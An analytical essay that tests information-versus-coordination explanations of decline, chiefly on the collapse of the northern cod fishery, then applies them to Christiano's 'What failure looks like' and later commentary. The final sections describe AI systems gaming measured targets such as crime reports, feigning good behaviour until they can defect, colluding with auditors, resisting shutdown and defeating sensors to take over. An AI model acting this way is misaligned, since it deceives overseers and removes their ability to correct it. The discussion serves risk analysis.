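Even if uncertainty prevents cooperation and a lack of cooperation keeps people uncertain, blaming a decline on one failure or the other need not be arbitrary. The information test and the single-owner test identify what would have changed the outcome, whatever first caused the problem, and they still give different results in these examples.

| Case | Would accurate information about the danger lead to a remedy? | Would a single owner act on what people already knew? |
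|---|---|---|
| Two governments that see the lake shrinking but doubt each other | No | Yes |
| Ten players with a threshold between 100 and 200 chips | Usually | Yes |
| Villagers deciding whether to water twice | Yes | No |
| Villagers deciding whether to pay for a survey | No | Yes |

The first row depends on limiting the information test to facts about the decline. If the test also covered what each government expects of the other, it would count every assurance problem as a failure to perceive, even though both governments can see that the lake is shrinking.

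Either knowing the threshold or having one person own all ten accounts would be enough for the ten players. Eight of ten groups succeeded once they knew the threshold, and a single owner would buy 200 chips without knowing it, because each chip is worth €2 to him and costs at most €1.

The village has to decide whether to keep watering a second time and whether to pay for a survey, and each decision needs its own diagnosis. An owner who believed there was a one-in-50 chance of serious damage would expect each second watering to cost him 24 coins, less than the 50 it earns. He would therefore keep watering, so the immediate obstacle to stopping is ignorance. But he would also pay 200 coins for a survey worth 460 to him, and the households do not. Telling them again that the survey is worthwhile would change nothing, because they already know. Their failure to coordinate over the survey caused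 their failure to perceive the damage, and explaining this requires distinguishing between the two failures.

Tobacco is harder to diagnose because smokers and companies have to be considered separately. The companies already knew much of what they publicly denied. Information changed many smokers' behaviour. Cigarette consumption per adult in the United States peaked in 1963, and the Surgeon General's report on smoking and health appeared the following January. Addiction kept many other people smoking even though they knew the risk.

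The companies were also spending money to keep people from receiving accurate information or believing it. They were likely to answer a health campaign with an advertising campaign. Lawsuits eventually opened the companies' files and made deception more expensive. When someone profits from public ignorance, the information test can correctly show that people lacked information, but getting it to them may require the same penalties and rules as fixing a failure to coordinate.

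## Did anyone see the northern cod collapse coming?

Northern cod live off eastern Canada, from southern Labrador to the northern Grand Bank. Fisheries managers call the area 2J3KL, after its three statistical divisions. On 2 July 1992 the Canadian government closed the fishery for what it said would be two years, and about 19,000 fishers and plant workers lost their livelihoods. The moratorium lasted until 2024, though limited inshore fishing continued in most of those years.

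Many people saw part of the decline. Inshore fishers complained of falling catches in the mid-1980s, and three university biologists supported them in 1986. By early 1989, government scientists had concluded that boats were taking cod at about twice the intended rate. But in 1990 government scientists still thought catches of around 200,000 tonnes a year would leave the stock steady or growing.

### Foreign fleets and the 200-mile limit

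*Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock* (Harris, 1990) put the average catch in the century before 1950 at about 250,000 tonnes a year, which the stock sustained without obvious signs of decline. From the 1950s, powerful trawlers could reach the deep water where cod gather to spawn. Catches peaked at about 800,000 tonnes in 1968. Foreign fleets, led by Portugal, Spain and the Soviet Union, took about 690,000 tonnes of that.

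The total catch then fell to 139,000 tonnes by 1978. Inshore fishers, who wait for cod to come near the coast each summer, caught about 160,000 tonnes in 1959 but only 35,000 in 1974.

The fishing countries could see their catches falling. Until 1973 their joint commission regulated little except the mesh size of nets, because the countries thought a stock would sustain itself if enough young fish escaped. They then agreed on quotas, but set them too high to restrain anybody. Baird, Bishop and Murphy report in *Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels* that the fleets caught far less than the quotas of 1973 to 1976 allowed.

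On 1 January 1977 Canada took control of fishing out to 200 nautical miles. According to *The Northern Cod Crisis* (Emery 1992), a background paper for Canada's Parliament, only 3 to 5 per cent of the stock was outside that limit on average. Canada cut foreign fleets' allocations and chose a low fishing rate so that the stock could rebuild.

Hopes for the fishery rose quickly. Companies borrowed heavily to buy boats and build processing plants, and in 1982 a federal task force projected a Canadian quota of 400,000 tonnes by 1987. In 1983, scientists thought the spawning stock had reached its target of 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes. So from 1984 they advised fishing at the department's normal target rate, F0.1, which meant catching about 16 per cent of the available cod each year.

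Scientists later estimated that by 1984 the stock had recovered to about two and a half times its mid-1970s low. But at the time they thought it was larger still, and did not realise how heavily Canadian boats were fishing it.

### How good catch rates hid heavy fishing

Scientists reconstruct the number of cod from the catch. For each year class (all the cod hatched in one year), they add up the fish caught at every age and allow for natural deaths. This works well once a year class has passed through the fishery. For cod still in the sea, they must estimate what fraction the boats caught in the latest year. A catch of 100 million fish means there were 500 million if the boats caught 20 per cent of them, but only about 300 million if they caught 33 per cent.

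The department's scientists chose the fraction by comparing their reconstruction with two indices of abundance: the offshore trawlers' catch per hour, and the number of cod that research vessels caught by towing a net at randomly chosen places.

The trawlers' catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, returning to the level of the early 1960s. Part of this increase came from growth in the stock. But Canadian trawlers had seldom fished the two northern divisions before 1978, so their crews were still learning where to find cod, and they were also getting better equipment for navigation and finding fish. Because cod gather in dense groups, a skilled crew can keep filling its nets from the remaining groups while the total shrinks, whereas a research vessel also tows its net through places the cod have left.

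Suppose a stock begins with 1,000 fish, there are no births or natural deaths, and boats catch 200 fish a year. The boats move to the densest remaining groups, so after a year their catch rate has fallen by only 10 per cent, although a fifth of the fish are gone. A scientist who assumes that catch rates fall in proportion to the stock concludes that the 200 fish caught were 10 per cent of the stock, which must have begun with 2,000.

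| After year | Total caught | Fish really left | Catch rate (start = 100) | Estimated original stock | Estimated fish left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 | 800 | 90 | 2,000 | 1,800 |
| 2 | 400 | 600 | 75 | 1,600 | 1,200 |
| 3 | 600 | 400 | 50 | 1,200 | 600 |

Each new year of data lowers the estimate of how many fish there were at the start, and by the time the estimate is nearly right, more than half the fish are gone.

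The scientists who assessed the stock had survey results to compare with the catch rates, but they compromised between the two. In *Assessment of the Cod Stock in NAFO Divisions 2J+3KL*, Baird and Bishop (1986) calculated that the Canadian surveys implied a fishing mortality (the rate at which boats remove fish) of 0.45 to 0.50 for 1985, or 0.35 to 0.40 if they discounted one suspicious value. The target was 0.20. Catch rates implied only 0.15 to 0.20, and a West German survey implied about 0.25. Baird and Bishop settled on 0.25.

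At the natural death rate they assumed, a fishing mortality of 0.25 means boats catch about 20 per cent of the fish fully exposed to fishing each year, and 0.45 means 33 per cent. In the example above, the lower rate implies 500 million fish and the higher rate 300 million.

Baird and Bishop also had a reason to doubt the surveys. Research vessels had found far fewer cod in 1985, and in one division the estimate had dropped to almost half the previous year's. But the water was unusually cold, which might have driven cod out of the survey area or up off the bottom. The cold could also explain why the vessels had found fewer flatfish, which boats hardly fished. This explanation was reasonable, but it led the scientists to discount their most worrying evidence.

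In 1986 the research vessels caught many more cod than before, an increase too large for growth in the stock to explain fully. Scientists already suspected that the two previous surveys were too low, so they found the high one easier to accept. Baird and Bishop (1987), in *Assessment of the cod stock in NAFO divisions 2J+3KL*, calculated that boats could take 293,000 tonnes in 1988 at the target fishing rate. By 1990, scientists thought the stock in 1986 had been only about 60 per cent of the size estimated in 1987.

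The downward revisions continued after scientists discovered the error. In 1989 they believed the stock had been roughly steady at one million tonnes since 1984. A year later, CAFSAC's *Advice on the Management of Groundfish Stocks* (1990), written by the department's scientific advisory committee, put the 1989 stock at close to 800,000 tonnes, after a slight decline. In the 1989 assessment, the committee had again taken the midpoint between the survey and catch-rate estimates, even though the surveys fitted the reconstruction much better.

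### Warnings from the coast

The inshore catch fell from 113,000 tonnes in 1982 to 72,000 in 1986. Many inshore fishers blamed offshore trawlers for catching the cod before they reached the coast. The Newfoundland Inshore Fisheries Association commissioned Keats, Steele and Green, three biologists at Memorial University, to review the department's science. They reported in 1986 that the department was overestimating the stock and that offshore fishing was a likely cause of the poor inshore catches.

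Poor inshore catches did not prove that the stock was in trouble, because water temperature affects how many cod come near the coast. The department also had no good measure of how hard inshore fishers were working. Baird and Bishop tried using the slips that fish plants filled in when they bought cod, but a slip did not record how many nets or traps the fisher had used. They had slips for only two years, during which the catch per slip stayed mostly stable while the total inshore catch fell. Trawlers recorded tonnes caught and hours fished, which fitted the model, so their crews' experience counted for more than that of inshore fishers.

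The inshore catch then recovered to about 102,000 tonnes in 1988 and 113,000 in 1990, which seemed to weaken the fishers' case. But the recovery was as misleading as the trawlers' catch rates had been. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* later showed that the fishers had kept their catches up by fishing harder. They used smaller meshes and larger traps, and left their nets in the water for longer. Between 1980 and 1991, the catch rates they reported fell by 40 per cent for traps and 75 per cent for gillnets. Unreported catches may have trebled by the end of the period.

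The department's scientists came to agree with the critics in the autumn of 1988. Trawler catch rates had fallen again, and a new statistical method relied less on the scientists' judgement. By early 1989, using all of the 1988 data, they had calculated that boats could take only 125,000 tonnes that year at the target fishing rate, less than half the previous quota.

On 8 February 1989 the fisheries minister announced a provisional quota of 235,000 tonnes. According to Emery, the aim was to "minimize job losses and maintain the stock close to its present size". Four days later the government appointed a seven-member panel, led by Memorial University president Leslie Harris, to review the science.

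The panel concluded that boats had been fishing at at least twice the intended rate since 1977. Harris wrote that scientists had been "lulled by false data signals" and were somewhat overconfident. He thought they might have treated the inshore fishers' growing scepticism as a warning if they had been less committed to the idea that their strategy was working. The panel urged an immediate cut in fishing mortality from at least 0.45 to 0.30, and then to 0.20 as soon as feasible.

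Harris warned that recent catches could cause a "potentially very serious decline", but he saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival and did not predict the collapse. In March 1990 the government accepted all but a few of the panel's main recommendations. The exceptions included a further cut in that year's quota.

### Advice, quotas and catches

Published figures for these years differ, partly because officials later revised provisional catches. Dates vary too, and Emery gives both June 1992 and July 1991 for the moratorium. The table uses the assessment reports where possible and gives a range where reports differ. All figures are in thousands of tonnes, except the fishing mortality in the row for 1990.

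| Year | Scientific advice | Quota | Catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1986 | Fish at the target rate, as then calculated | 266 | 251–252 |
| 1987 | Fish at the target rate, as then calculated | 256 | 235 |
| 1988 | 293 at the target rate | 266 | 266–269 |
| 1989 | 125 at the target rate | 235 | 240–253 |
| 1990 | Harris panel: cut fishing mortality to 0.30 at once | 197–199 | 219 |
| 1991 | Options from 100 to 215 | 190 | 150–171 |
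| 1992 | By mid-year: 50–79 at the target rate, but catch as little as possible | 120, then closed | About 35 by mid-year |

The figures vary. For example, Baird and colleagues give the advice for 1988 as 266,000 tonnes in their abstract and about 290,000 in their text, while the original assessment has 293,000. The higher catch figure for 1991 uses Canadian surveillance estimates of what foreign boats took.

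In 1988 the government allowed less fishing than the target rate would have permitted, according to the assessment it had. In 1989 it allowed nearly twice what the target rate would have permitted. The advice for 1991 was less clear. CAFSAC offered four options from 100,000 to 215,000 tonnes, all of which it called biologically acceptable. It said the state of the spawning stock did not require an immediate cut to the target rate, because the large 1986 year class would probably increase the stock in 1993. The government set the quota at 190,000 tonnes, within CAFSAC's range.

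Others outside the department shared this optimism. U.S. GLOBEC's *Northern Cod*, an undated account from an American ocean research programme, predicted further growth if catches did not exceed about 200,000 tonnes a year.

In early 1992 trawlers found fewer and smaller cod. The Canadian government cut the quota from 185,000 tonnes to 120,000 in February and asked other countries to take similar measures. The European Community's fleets fished the part of the Grand Bank outside Canada's limit, so the European Commission convened scientists in London in March to check the Canadian findings (EC Group of Experts, *An Assessment of the Stock of Cod in NAFO Divisions 2J3KL*, 1992).

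In June, scientists advising the Northwest Atlantic Fisheries Organization agreed that the stock had declined rapidly, for unclear reasons, and was at or near its lowest observed level (NAFO 1992). Emery put the spawning stock at between 72,000 and 110,000 tonnes, compared with about 400,000 four years earlier. The government closed the fishery in July.

### Who or what was to blame?

Weak science did harm at two stages. Optimistic forecasts after 1977 encouraged companies to build more boats and plants than the stock could support. Later, optimistic assessments led ministers to set quotas too high, and by then thousands of jobs depended on those quotas. Harris held the department's scientific management partly responsible, along with its peer review, which had failed to catch the error.

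Other writers put more of the blame on the government. Chisholm, in *The Role of Weak Fisheries Science in the Northern Cod Stock Collapse*, argues that the weak science was useful to federal politicians because it helped legitimise their policy aims. Two of the biologists who wrote the 1986 warning later collaborated on an article with an accusatory title, *The Managed Commercial Annihilation of Northern Cod* (Steele, Andersen and Green).

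In 1997, Hutchings, Walters and Haedrich argued in a Canadian fisheries journal that the government's control of information had interfered with science. They thought officials had discouraged scientists from airing disagreement and uncertainty, and that consensus reports had hidden both. Scientists from the department, including Baird, rejected this account in the same journal and defended how they reviewed assessments.

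The assessments give each side some support. Baird and Bishop set out the conflicting estimates of fishing mortality in their 1986 paper, so any specialist could read about the disagreement. But a minister who looked only at the recommended catch would not have known that it depended on a compromise between estimates that differed by a factor of two or more. In 1989 the government openly chose a higher quota than advised and gave its reasons, so it had no need to suppress the advice.

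*The Social Construction and Reconstruction of a Scientific Crisis* (Finlayson, 1991) is a sociological study of how the scientists who made the 1977 to 1990 assessments drew confident conclusions from data that could support several readings. Finlayson attributed much of their certainty to their institution and its expectation that the stock would recover.

Baird and colleagues' account fits this interpretation quite well. They admit that choosing a fishing mortality was partly subjective and that the criteria sometimes changed from year to year. They usually settled on a stock size midway between the two indices, and saw no justification for giving either more weight. Still, scientists could not have gone on believing whatever suited the department, because a few more years of data forced them to change their minds, though too slowly.

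Researchers also disagree about whether fishing alone destroyed the stock. Hutchings and Myers concluded in 1994 that overfishing had caused the collapse, and found little evidence that cold water was responsible. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics of Canadian inshore fisheries* supports their conclusion by showing that inshore catch rates fell gradually over a decade, not just in the cold years of the early 1990s.

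But the stock kept shrinking after the fishery closed, which recorded catches cannot explain. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2026* (2026) estimates that natural mortality among cod aged five and over rose from below 0.4 to a peak of 2.5 around 1992 to 1994. At that rate, more than 90 per cent would die within a year. Capelin, the small fish cod rely on for food, collapsed in 1991. The department links the wider ecosystem collapse to both extreme cold and overfishing.

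Scientists infer natural mortality largely from fish that disappear without appearing in the reported catch, so cod that crews landed illegally or threw back dead can be mistaken for cod killed by the cold. The department's model allows for under-reporting, but nobody knows exactly how much there was. The most likely explanation is that heavy fishing had already left the stock small and short of older fish when conditions turned bad.

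If catches had stayed at 125,000 tonnes a year from 1989 to 1991, boats would have taken about 235,000 to 270,000 tonnes less in total than they did, roughly 30% of a stock of about 800,000 tonnes. How many of those fish would have survived the following years is uncertain.

### The two tests, period by period

For northern cod, the answers to the information test and the single-owner test changed as the evidence and the people in control changed.

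| Period | Would accurate information have led to a remedy? | Would a single owner have acted on what people knew? |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–1976 | Probably not | Yes |
| 1977–1985 | Probably | No |
| 1986–1988 | In part | Possibly |
| 1989 | No, or not enough of one | Probably |
| 1990–1992 | Probably | Probably |

Before 1977, the countries fishing northern cod failed mainly to coordinate. The total catch fell from about 800,000 tonnes in 1968 to 214,000 in 1976, so every country had good evidence of decline. A single owner would have had strong reason to fish less, but the countries faced a commons dilemma, in which any country that held back would have left its fish to the others.

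From 1977 to 1985, the main failure was one of perception. Canada controlled nearly all of the stock, wanted it to rebuild and based its quotas on scientific advice. A correct estimate of the stock would probably have kept quotas lower, especially in the early years, before companies came to depend on larger catches. Even a single owner with only the official estimates would have thought his plan was working.

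Between 1986 and 1988, inshore fishers and the biologists they hired largely identified the problem, but the minister set the quotas, and he received advice that boats could safely take more cod than he was allowing. This was still a failure to perceive, in the sense used here, because the knowledge had not reached the minister in a form that he or his scientists believed.

Ministers received accurate advice in 1989, and their response is the best evidence of what they would have done with it earlier. Fishing at the target rate required a cut of 53 per cent from the 1988 quota, but the minister cut it by 12 per cent. Better science in 1986 might therefore have produced only a modest reduction. A single owner might have been more cautious even with the existing science, because he would have borne the whole loss if the surveys were right and the catch rates wrong. He might at least have paid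 for more surveys before deciding.

The 1989 decision was mainly a failure to coordinate in the broad sense. The minister knew the lower figure, but adopting it would have meant immediate job losses, while the benefits would come later. A single owner would have had good reason to set the catch well below 235,000 tonnes, because cod are cheaper to catch when there are more of them and the scientists had just discovered how wrong their estimates could be. He might not have gone all the way down to 125,000 tonnes, though, because scientists expected the stock to hold steady with a catch of 235,000.

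Ignorance again played a large part in 1990 and 1991. Scientists knew that boats were taking too many cod, but not that the stock was about to collapse. When alarming evidence arrived in 1992, the government cut the quota within weeks and closed the fishery within months, which suggests that an earlier forecast of collapse would have had some effect. But few cod were left by then, so closing the fishery meant giving up less than it would have in 1990.

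Throughout these years there was also a commons dilemma beyond the 200-mile line, where European boats kept fishing despite an international moratorium that had begun in 1986. Canada estimated that foreign boats caught 48,900 tonnes in 1991, more than a quarter of the total catch. Only in September 1992 did the European Community agree not to fish northern cod there in 1993. Foreign fishing made the problem worse, but Canadian boats took most of the cod under quotas that Canada had set.

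### The fishery reopens

The spawning stock reached its lowest point in 1995 and recovered very slowly. Between 2003 and 2005, the offshore survey index was still below 2 per cent of its average in the 1980s (Fisheries and Oceans Canada, 2006). Numbers rose more quickly between 2010 and 2016, then levelled off.

For years, the department used the average spawning stock of the 1980s as its limit reference point, below which it considers a stock to be in a critical state. Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Stock assessment of northern cod (NAFO divisions 2J3KL) in 2019* (2019) put the stock at 48 per cent of that limit. In 2023 the department approved a new model that extends back to 1954. The department now sets the limit at 40 per cent of the spawning stock that would support the largest sustainable catch.

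By this new standard, northern cod were no longer in the critical zone. The government lifted the moratorium in 2024 and authorised the removal of 21,317 tonnes from all sources for the 2024–25 season. The spawning stock had been roughly stable since 2016, so its official status changed mainly because of the new method.

The limits have continued to fall as scientists have updated their estimates of how productive the stock is. Fisheries and Oceans Canada warns that this has made the stock's status appear to improve more than the increase in fish justifies. Its figures imply that it now calls the stock healthy above about 475,000 tonnes of spawning cod. After 1977, managers aimed for 1.2 to 1.8 million tonnes. The two figures come from different methods, and the sea may now support fewer cod, but the gap still shows how far a baseline can shift.

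The department estimates that the spawning stock has also grown, from 338,000 tonnes in 2024 to 542,000 in 2026 (95 per cent confidence interval 423,000 to 696,000). It puts the chance that the stock is in the healthy zone at 70 per cent. Fishing mortality in 2025 was about 0.04, less than a tenth of its level in the late 1980s.

The commercial quota has also risen quickly. In June 2026 the government raised it from 38,000 tonnes for 2025–26 (Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2025 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*) to 59,000 tonnes for 2026–27, citing the stock's new healthy status (Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *Northern cod quota to increase 55 per cent* (2026)). Inshore boats receive 70 per cent of the quota and the largest offshore vessels about 19 per cent (Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *2026-27 2J3KL Northern cod fishery management approach*).

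Scientists still have to decide what to do when their sources of data disagree. In recent years fishers have returned fewer tags from marked cod than expected, even though catches have risen. If the tag returns are reliable, boats are catching a smaller share of the stock, which means there are more cod in the sea. The 2025 assessment included tagging data up to 2024 (Fisheries and Oceans Canada's *NAFO Divisions 2J3KL Northern Cod (Gadus morhua) Stock Assessment to 2025* (2025)). In 2026 scientists left out all tagging data after 2019, which stopped their estimates of past years from shifting each time they added new data. They thus rejected the more optimistic evidence, whereas their predecessors in the 1980s had chosen a figure between the conflicting estimates. They do not yet know why fishers are returning fewer tags, and the 2025 research survey was incomplete.

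Oceans North (2026), a Canadian conservation group, objected to the larger quota on the day the government announced it, and pointed out that the government had also expanded recreational fishing to seven days a week. If other catches stay near last year's level of about 5,000 tonnes, total removals will be around 64,000 tonnes. If removals stay at that level each year, the department projects a 44 per cent chance that the spawning stock will be smaller in 2029 than in 2026, and a 5 per cent chance that it will be back in the critical zone.

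## Which failure does "What failure looks like" describe?

The managers of northern cod trusted the trawlers' catch rate, which stayed high while boats fished the stock hard. In his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, the AI researcher Paul Christiano described how a whole society might come to depend on numbers like that. Many later stories in which people slowly lose control to AI build on the essay, although he wrote that none of its concerns were new.

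Christiano wanted an alternative to the familiar picture of a single powerful AI that surprises its makers and seizes control. In his essay, he assumes that companies and governments use AI widely, and that researchers have not solved what he calls intent alignment, building AI systems that try to do what their operators want. However, he said in the comments that his median expectation was that people would solve this problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

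Part I is about measurement. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work. Trial and error can't be relied on to help Bob decide whether Alice would create the kind of society he wants, because no quick result shows whether the help was any good. Machine learning, in which a program adjusts itself to score better, helps far more with the first task than with the second. Christiano argues that as AI takes over more decisions, easily measured goals will shape society more and people's intentions less.

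Part II is about AI systems that seek influence. Training keeps whatever performs well, and a system that sought influence would perform well because doing so would help it gain influence. Testing for good behaviour may not remove such systems, since they also gain influence by seeming well behaved. They would cooperate until people could no longer recover from many automated systems failing at once, and then stop cooperating.

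### A police force judged by reported crime

One of Christiano's examples is the difference between reducing reported crime and preventing crime. In a hypothetical city, people commit 10,000 crimes a year and victims report half of them. The city tells an AI system to reduce the number of reports, and the system tries several policies.

| Policy | Crimes committed | Share reported | Crimes reported |
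|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10,000 | 50% | 5,000 |
| Better street lighting | 9,000 | 50% | 4,500 |
| A longer complaint form | 10,000 | 40% | 4,000 |
| Fewer patrols, and officers who discourage complaints | 11,000 | 30% | 3,300 |

The last policy produces the fewest reports and the most crime. By trying enough policies, the system can find one that lowers reports without lowering crime, even if it has no plan to deceive the city.

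The city could discover this by surveying a random sample of residents about whether anyone had robbed or attacked them. It could then tell the system to lower the survey figure instead. Christiano expects repairs like this to work for a while. But a system could also lower the survey figure by making residents afraid to answer honestly, and the next repair would be harder to design. Eventually, finding better measures becomes too complicated for people, so they hand that job to AI systems too and judge those systems by another number.

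Police forces have done something similar without AI. Sam Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, describes CompStat, which American police departments use to track crime and police activity, and which affects officers' promotions. According to a podcast Clarke cites, New York's reported crime fell by 80 per cent in one year, while officers said in interviews that the real fall was about 40 per cent. If both figures are right, a crime had become only a third as likely to appear in the statistics. People found out because the officers knew what was happening and some of them talked.

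Clarke thought people might find it harder to catch machine learning systems tampering with a measure, because such systems are hard to interpret. Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, replied that AI systems are easier to interpret than people. He thought that replacing police officers with AI systems one at a time should not make a force much more opaque, though replacing the whole force with a single system might. Clarke accepted the distinction but was unsure whether an institution made up of AI systems would keep a structure that people could follow.

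### A vague sense that something is wrong

Several claims in Part I describe failures to perceive. If AI optimises legislation to look as though it solves problems, it eventually weakens people's ability to see the problems. Intellectual elites are unsure whether the situation is good or bad, partly because people really are getting richer for a while. Christiano doubts there will be any "discrete point where consensus recognizes that things have gone off the rails".

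He gave some reasons in a talk, *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*. AI systems may be numerous and fast, and may have seen far more data about their field than any person has. At present, people who deploy an AI system often have to understand it well. AI could take over deployment too, and then fewer people would learn how anything works.

Many of the people in Part I do have a vague sense that something has gone wrong, and there may be large populist movements for reform, but these are mostly misdirected. In the invented city, residents might feel less safe every year while every official figure improved. They could march for change without knowing whether to demand more patrols, a different target or a new police chief. This still counts as a failure to perceive, because they cannot identify the cause.

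Christiano discusses coordination in a single sentence, where he writes that some states may really try to slow down but will quickly fall behind economically and militarily. He does not say whether such a state would slow down if it were sure its rivals would too (an assurance problem), or whether it would gain by racing ahead regardless (a commons dilemma).

Other claims describe people losing the ability to act. Millions of AI systems pursuing simple goals eventually oppose large-scale attempts to fix the problem, and people control institutions less and less effectively. Christiano explained in the comments that Part I covers the last moments when people could have prevented disaster, and that this period might seem short to an onlooker. Any diagnosis has to concern that period, because afterwards neither better information nor a world government would be likely to help.

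In Part II, Christiano expects people to understand the danger in general terms but to find it hard to tell how large the risk is. Precautions may also be expensive. People may therefore wait for a clear warning, such as an automated company that runs off with its investors' money. If they correct small failures well, they may never get a medium-sized one that would persuade them to pay for precautions.

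The students in the poker-chip game were in a similar position when they did not know where the threshold was. But Christiano does not attribute people's unwillingness to pay in Part II to competition. A single owner who was just as unsure about the size of the risk might also wait.

### Why couldn't people change course later?

Clarke found Part I unclear about why people could not simply correct the problem once it became obvious. He proposed five mechanisms that could lock it in:

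1. **Short-term incentives.** A police chief who gives up a tool that lowers reported crime risks his career, even if he knows the tool does harm.
2. **Regulatory capture.** People who profit from the systems lobby against limits on them.
3. **Genuine ambiguity.** Those who think all is well can cite figures, while those who disagree may have only a feeling that life could be better.
4. **Dependency and deskilling.** Once AI systems do most legal and medical work, society closes its law and medical schools and can no longer do without the systems.
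5. **Opposition.** The systems manipulate people or resist changes, because switching them off would worsen the figures they are trying to improve.

Clarke wrote that the first three can operate even when at least some people can see the harm, and that the last two can make the situation permanent. Short-term incentives and regulatory capture cause failures to coordinate in the broad sense. Ambiguity causes a failure to perceive if it affects the decision-makers.

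As a precedent, Clarke cited climate change, where he thought the first three mechanisms had delayed action. He noted that five oil companies had spent €251 million lobbying the European Union since 2010. But climate damage is hard to reverse because of physics, whereas the obstacles in Part I are society's dependence on AI and the AI systems' resistance.

He also cited the spread of farming, which may have made people less healthy for thousands of years. Farming communities grew larger than groups of foragers and displaced them, so a group that kept foraging risked destruction. After some generations, farmers could not return to foraging because they had too many people to feed and had probably lost some of the skills. Researchers dispute some of the evidence that early farmers were worse off.

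Clarke thinks the closest precedent to Part I is the British colonisation of New Zealand. Māori tribes sold land for goods such as guns and metal tools. Each tribe had a strong reason to trade, because tribes without guns suffered terribly in the Musket Wars. Trade made Māori better off at first, and around 540 chiefs signed the Māori version of the Treaty of Waitangi knowing that it would bring more settlers. Once the British had established themselves, they broke agreements about how they would use the land, confiscated more of it and went to war.

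By this account, even a tribe that foresaw the outcome would have needed guns to defend itself against its neighbours. Better information alone would probably not have saved its land, which suggests a failure to coordinate. A single Māori authority might have refused to sell, or demanded much better terms. Clarke reports that by 1848 the British had bought over 30 per cent of the country for about 225,000 New Zealand dollars in today's money.

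Clarke called these precedents far from decisive and suggested looking for cases in which the same mechanisms did not cause lock-in. The ozone treaty is one candidate, because governments restricted CFCs even though much of the world depended on refrigeration.

Shah liked the comparison with New Zealand, but thought that dependency and opposition were the main reasons to expect lock-in. He considered Clarke's first three mechanisms relevant but less important. If he is right, people in Part I remain stuck mostly because they have lost the capacity to act. Clarke's first three mechanisms are still needed to explain why they came to depend on the systems.

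### A more competent society

In 2021 Christiano published a longer story, in which society handles AI more competently than he expected but alignment turns out to be harder. AI systems design factories, manage investments and help armies decide what to buy. People can no longer follow the reasoning behind these decisions, so they judge the systems by results.

In "What failure looks like", people notice the early failures, such as an AI adviser putting a client's savings into a Ponzi scheme or a factory colluding with its auditors to report fake revenue. They respond by installing more sensors, auditing the auditors and penalising systems for frauds discovered later. These measures work against any fraud that somebody eventually discovers.

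Many people are frightened by how fast everything is changing, and they still understand enough to shut the whole thing down. One reason they don't is that a country that stopped alone would become militarily irrelevant, and the United States cannot count on China to stop too. Another is that people are getting better homes and products, and the harm is unclear.

When drones become a threat to cities, governments respond with surveillance, rules that make someone liable for each attack, and treaties against some of the worst abuses. Nobody really understands how these arrangements work, but people can tell they are safe and that the rules have not made the American economy much less competitive.

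Later, people can no longer distinguish real warnings from false ones. They train AI watchdogs to look for danger, but these can always produce a frightening story. Some AI auditors find nothing wrong, while others, trained to be more sceptical, always report a problem but can't demonstrate it in terms people understand. By the time AI systems finally take over the sensors and replace the records with good news, people are dead or powerless. Experts are not surprised, because they never knew how to build sensors that the systems could not eventually defeat.

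The society in this story coordinates fairly well against harms it can see, but a harm its instruments do not register ruins it. This suggests that better coordination would not have been enough if people had used it only against visible problems. But a shutdown was possible earlier, and fear of falling behind was one of the main things that prevented it. When a reader asked why countries could not negotiate a halt, Christiano answered that negotiating one might be the easiest way to avoid the disaster. He also said that a sufficiently competent world government could have prevented the disaster.

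Shah compared the story with a similar one by the AI researcher Andrew Critch. He thought both stories depended on a failure of intent alignment and a failure of coordination, and that removing or greatly reducing either failure would make both stories implausible. A failure of intent alignment means that people lack a technique for building AI systems that do what they want, which is different from a failure to perceive. The two are closely connected in Christiano's story, where people cannot train a system to do what they want partly because they cannot tell whether it has done so.

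### Would people notice in time?

The user Grue_Slinky raised three objections to Part I in *Critiquing "What failure looks like"*. The first was that people usually notice when a new tool gives bad answers. In the late 1940s the mathematician George Dantzig invented an efficient method for solving a large class of optimisation problems, and later tried to use it to plan his diet. The first solution included 500 gallons of vinegar. When he removed vinegar from the list of foods, the next solution included 200 bouillon cubes a day. After several more attempts he settled for a common-sense diet.

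One reply was that Part I concerns a world in which AI is responsible for a very large share of the economy, perhaps more than 90 per cent, which has no real historical precedent. Another was that Dantzig's computer only made suggestions, which he could ignore, while AI systems that act for themselves could do harm before anyone noticed. Dantzig could also see immediately that his diet was absurd. If it had been plausible but slowly damaged his health, he might not have noticed for years, and Part I is about mistakes of that kind.

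The second objection was that there was no particular sign of the problem by the end of the 2010s, although machine learning was already in wide use. Defenders gave two weak examples. One was biased algorithms, since nobody can measure fairness directly. But Shah, discussing a similar example in Clarke's essay, was not sure that people would prefer to return to purely human bias if it came with more crime and higher costs. The other was social media feeds that supposedly made users more extreme because extreme users are easier to predict. The comment that gave this example also noted that Yann LeCun, then a leading AI scientist at Facebook, had said the company no longer worked that way.

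Grue_Slinky also asked why measurement should matter more than other limitations of machine learning, such as its need for huge amounts of data or its weakness at working out causes. One commenter expected developers to overcome those other limitations and thought measurement was the most likely to remain a problem, but gave little evidence for this prediction.

A later critic read Part I as a story about competition, in which rivalry pushes companies and governments to adopt narrow AI tools that pursue easily measured targets. The critic doubted that the pressure to adopt them would be strong enough, arguing that the biggest technology companies have enormous cash reserves, governments can punish companies that cause serious harm, and police forces and bureaucracies hardly respond to outside pressure. The critic also argued that an unprecedented harm should produce unprecedented support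 for stopping it.

Christiano replied that he had not meant to limit the argument to narrow tools. He disagreed fairly strongly about competition but did not consider the point central. His argument assumed that AI would make measurable goals much easier to pursue than other goals, not that competition would become stronger. The critic added a note saying that Christiano had apparently not intended the competitive reading, and no longer fully endorsed that part of the post.

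They then discussed whether people could detect the problem once a system was in use. The critic pointed out that training needs feedback that takes little effort to collect, while people can put much more effort into checking a system already in use. In the invented city, the AI system might learn from weekly crime reports while criminologists spent years studying the actual crime. Because the system had never trained on the criminologists' findings, the critic saw little reason for it to learn to fool them.

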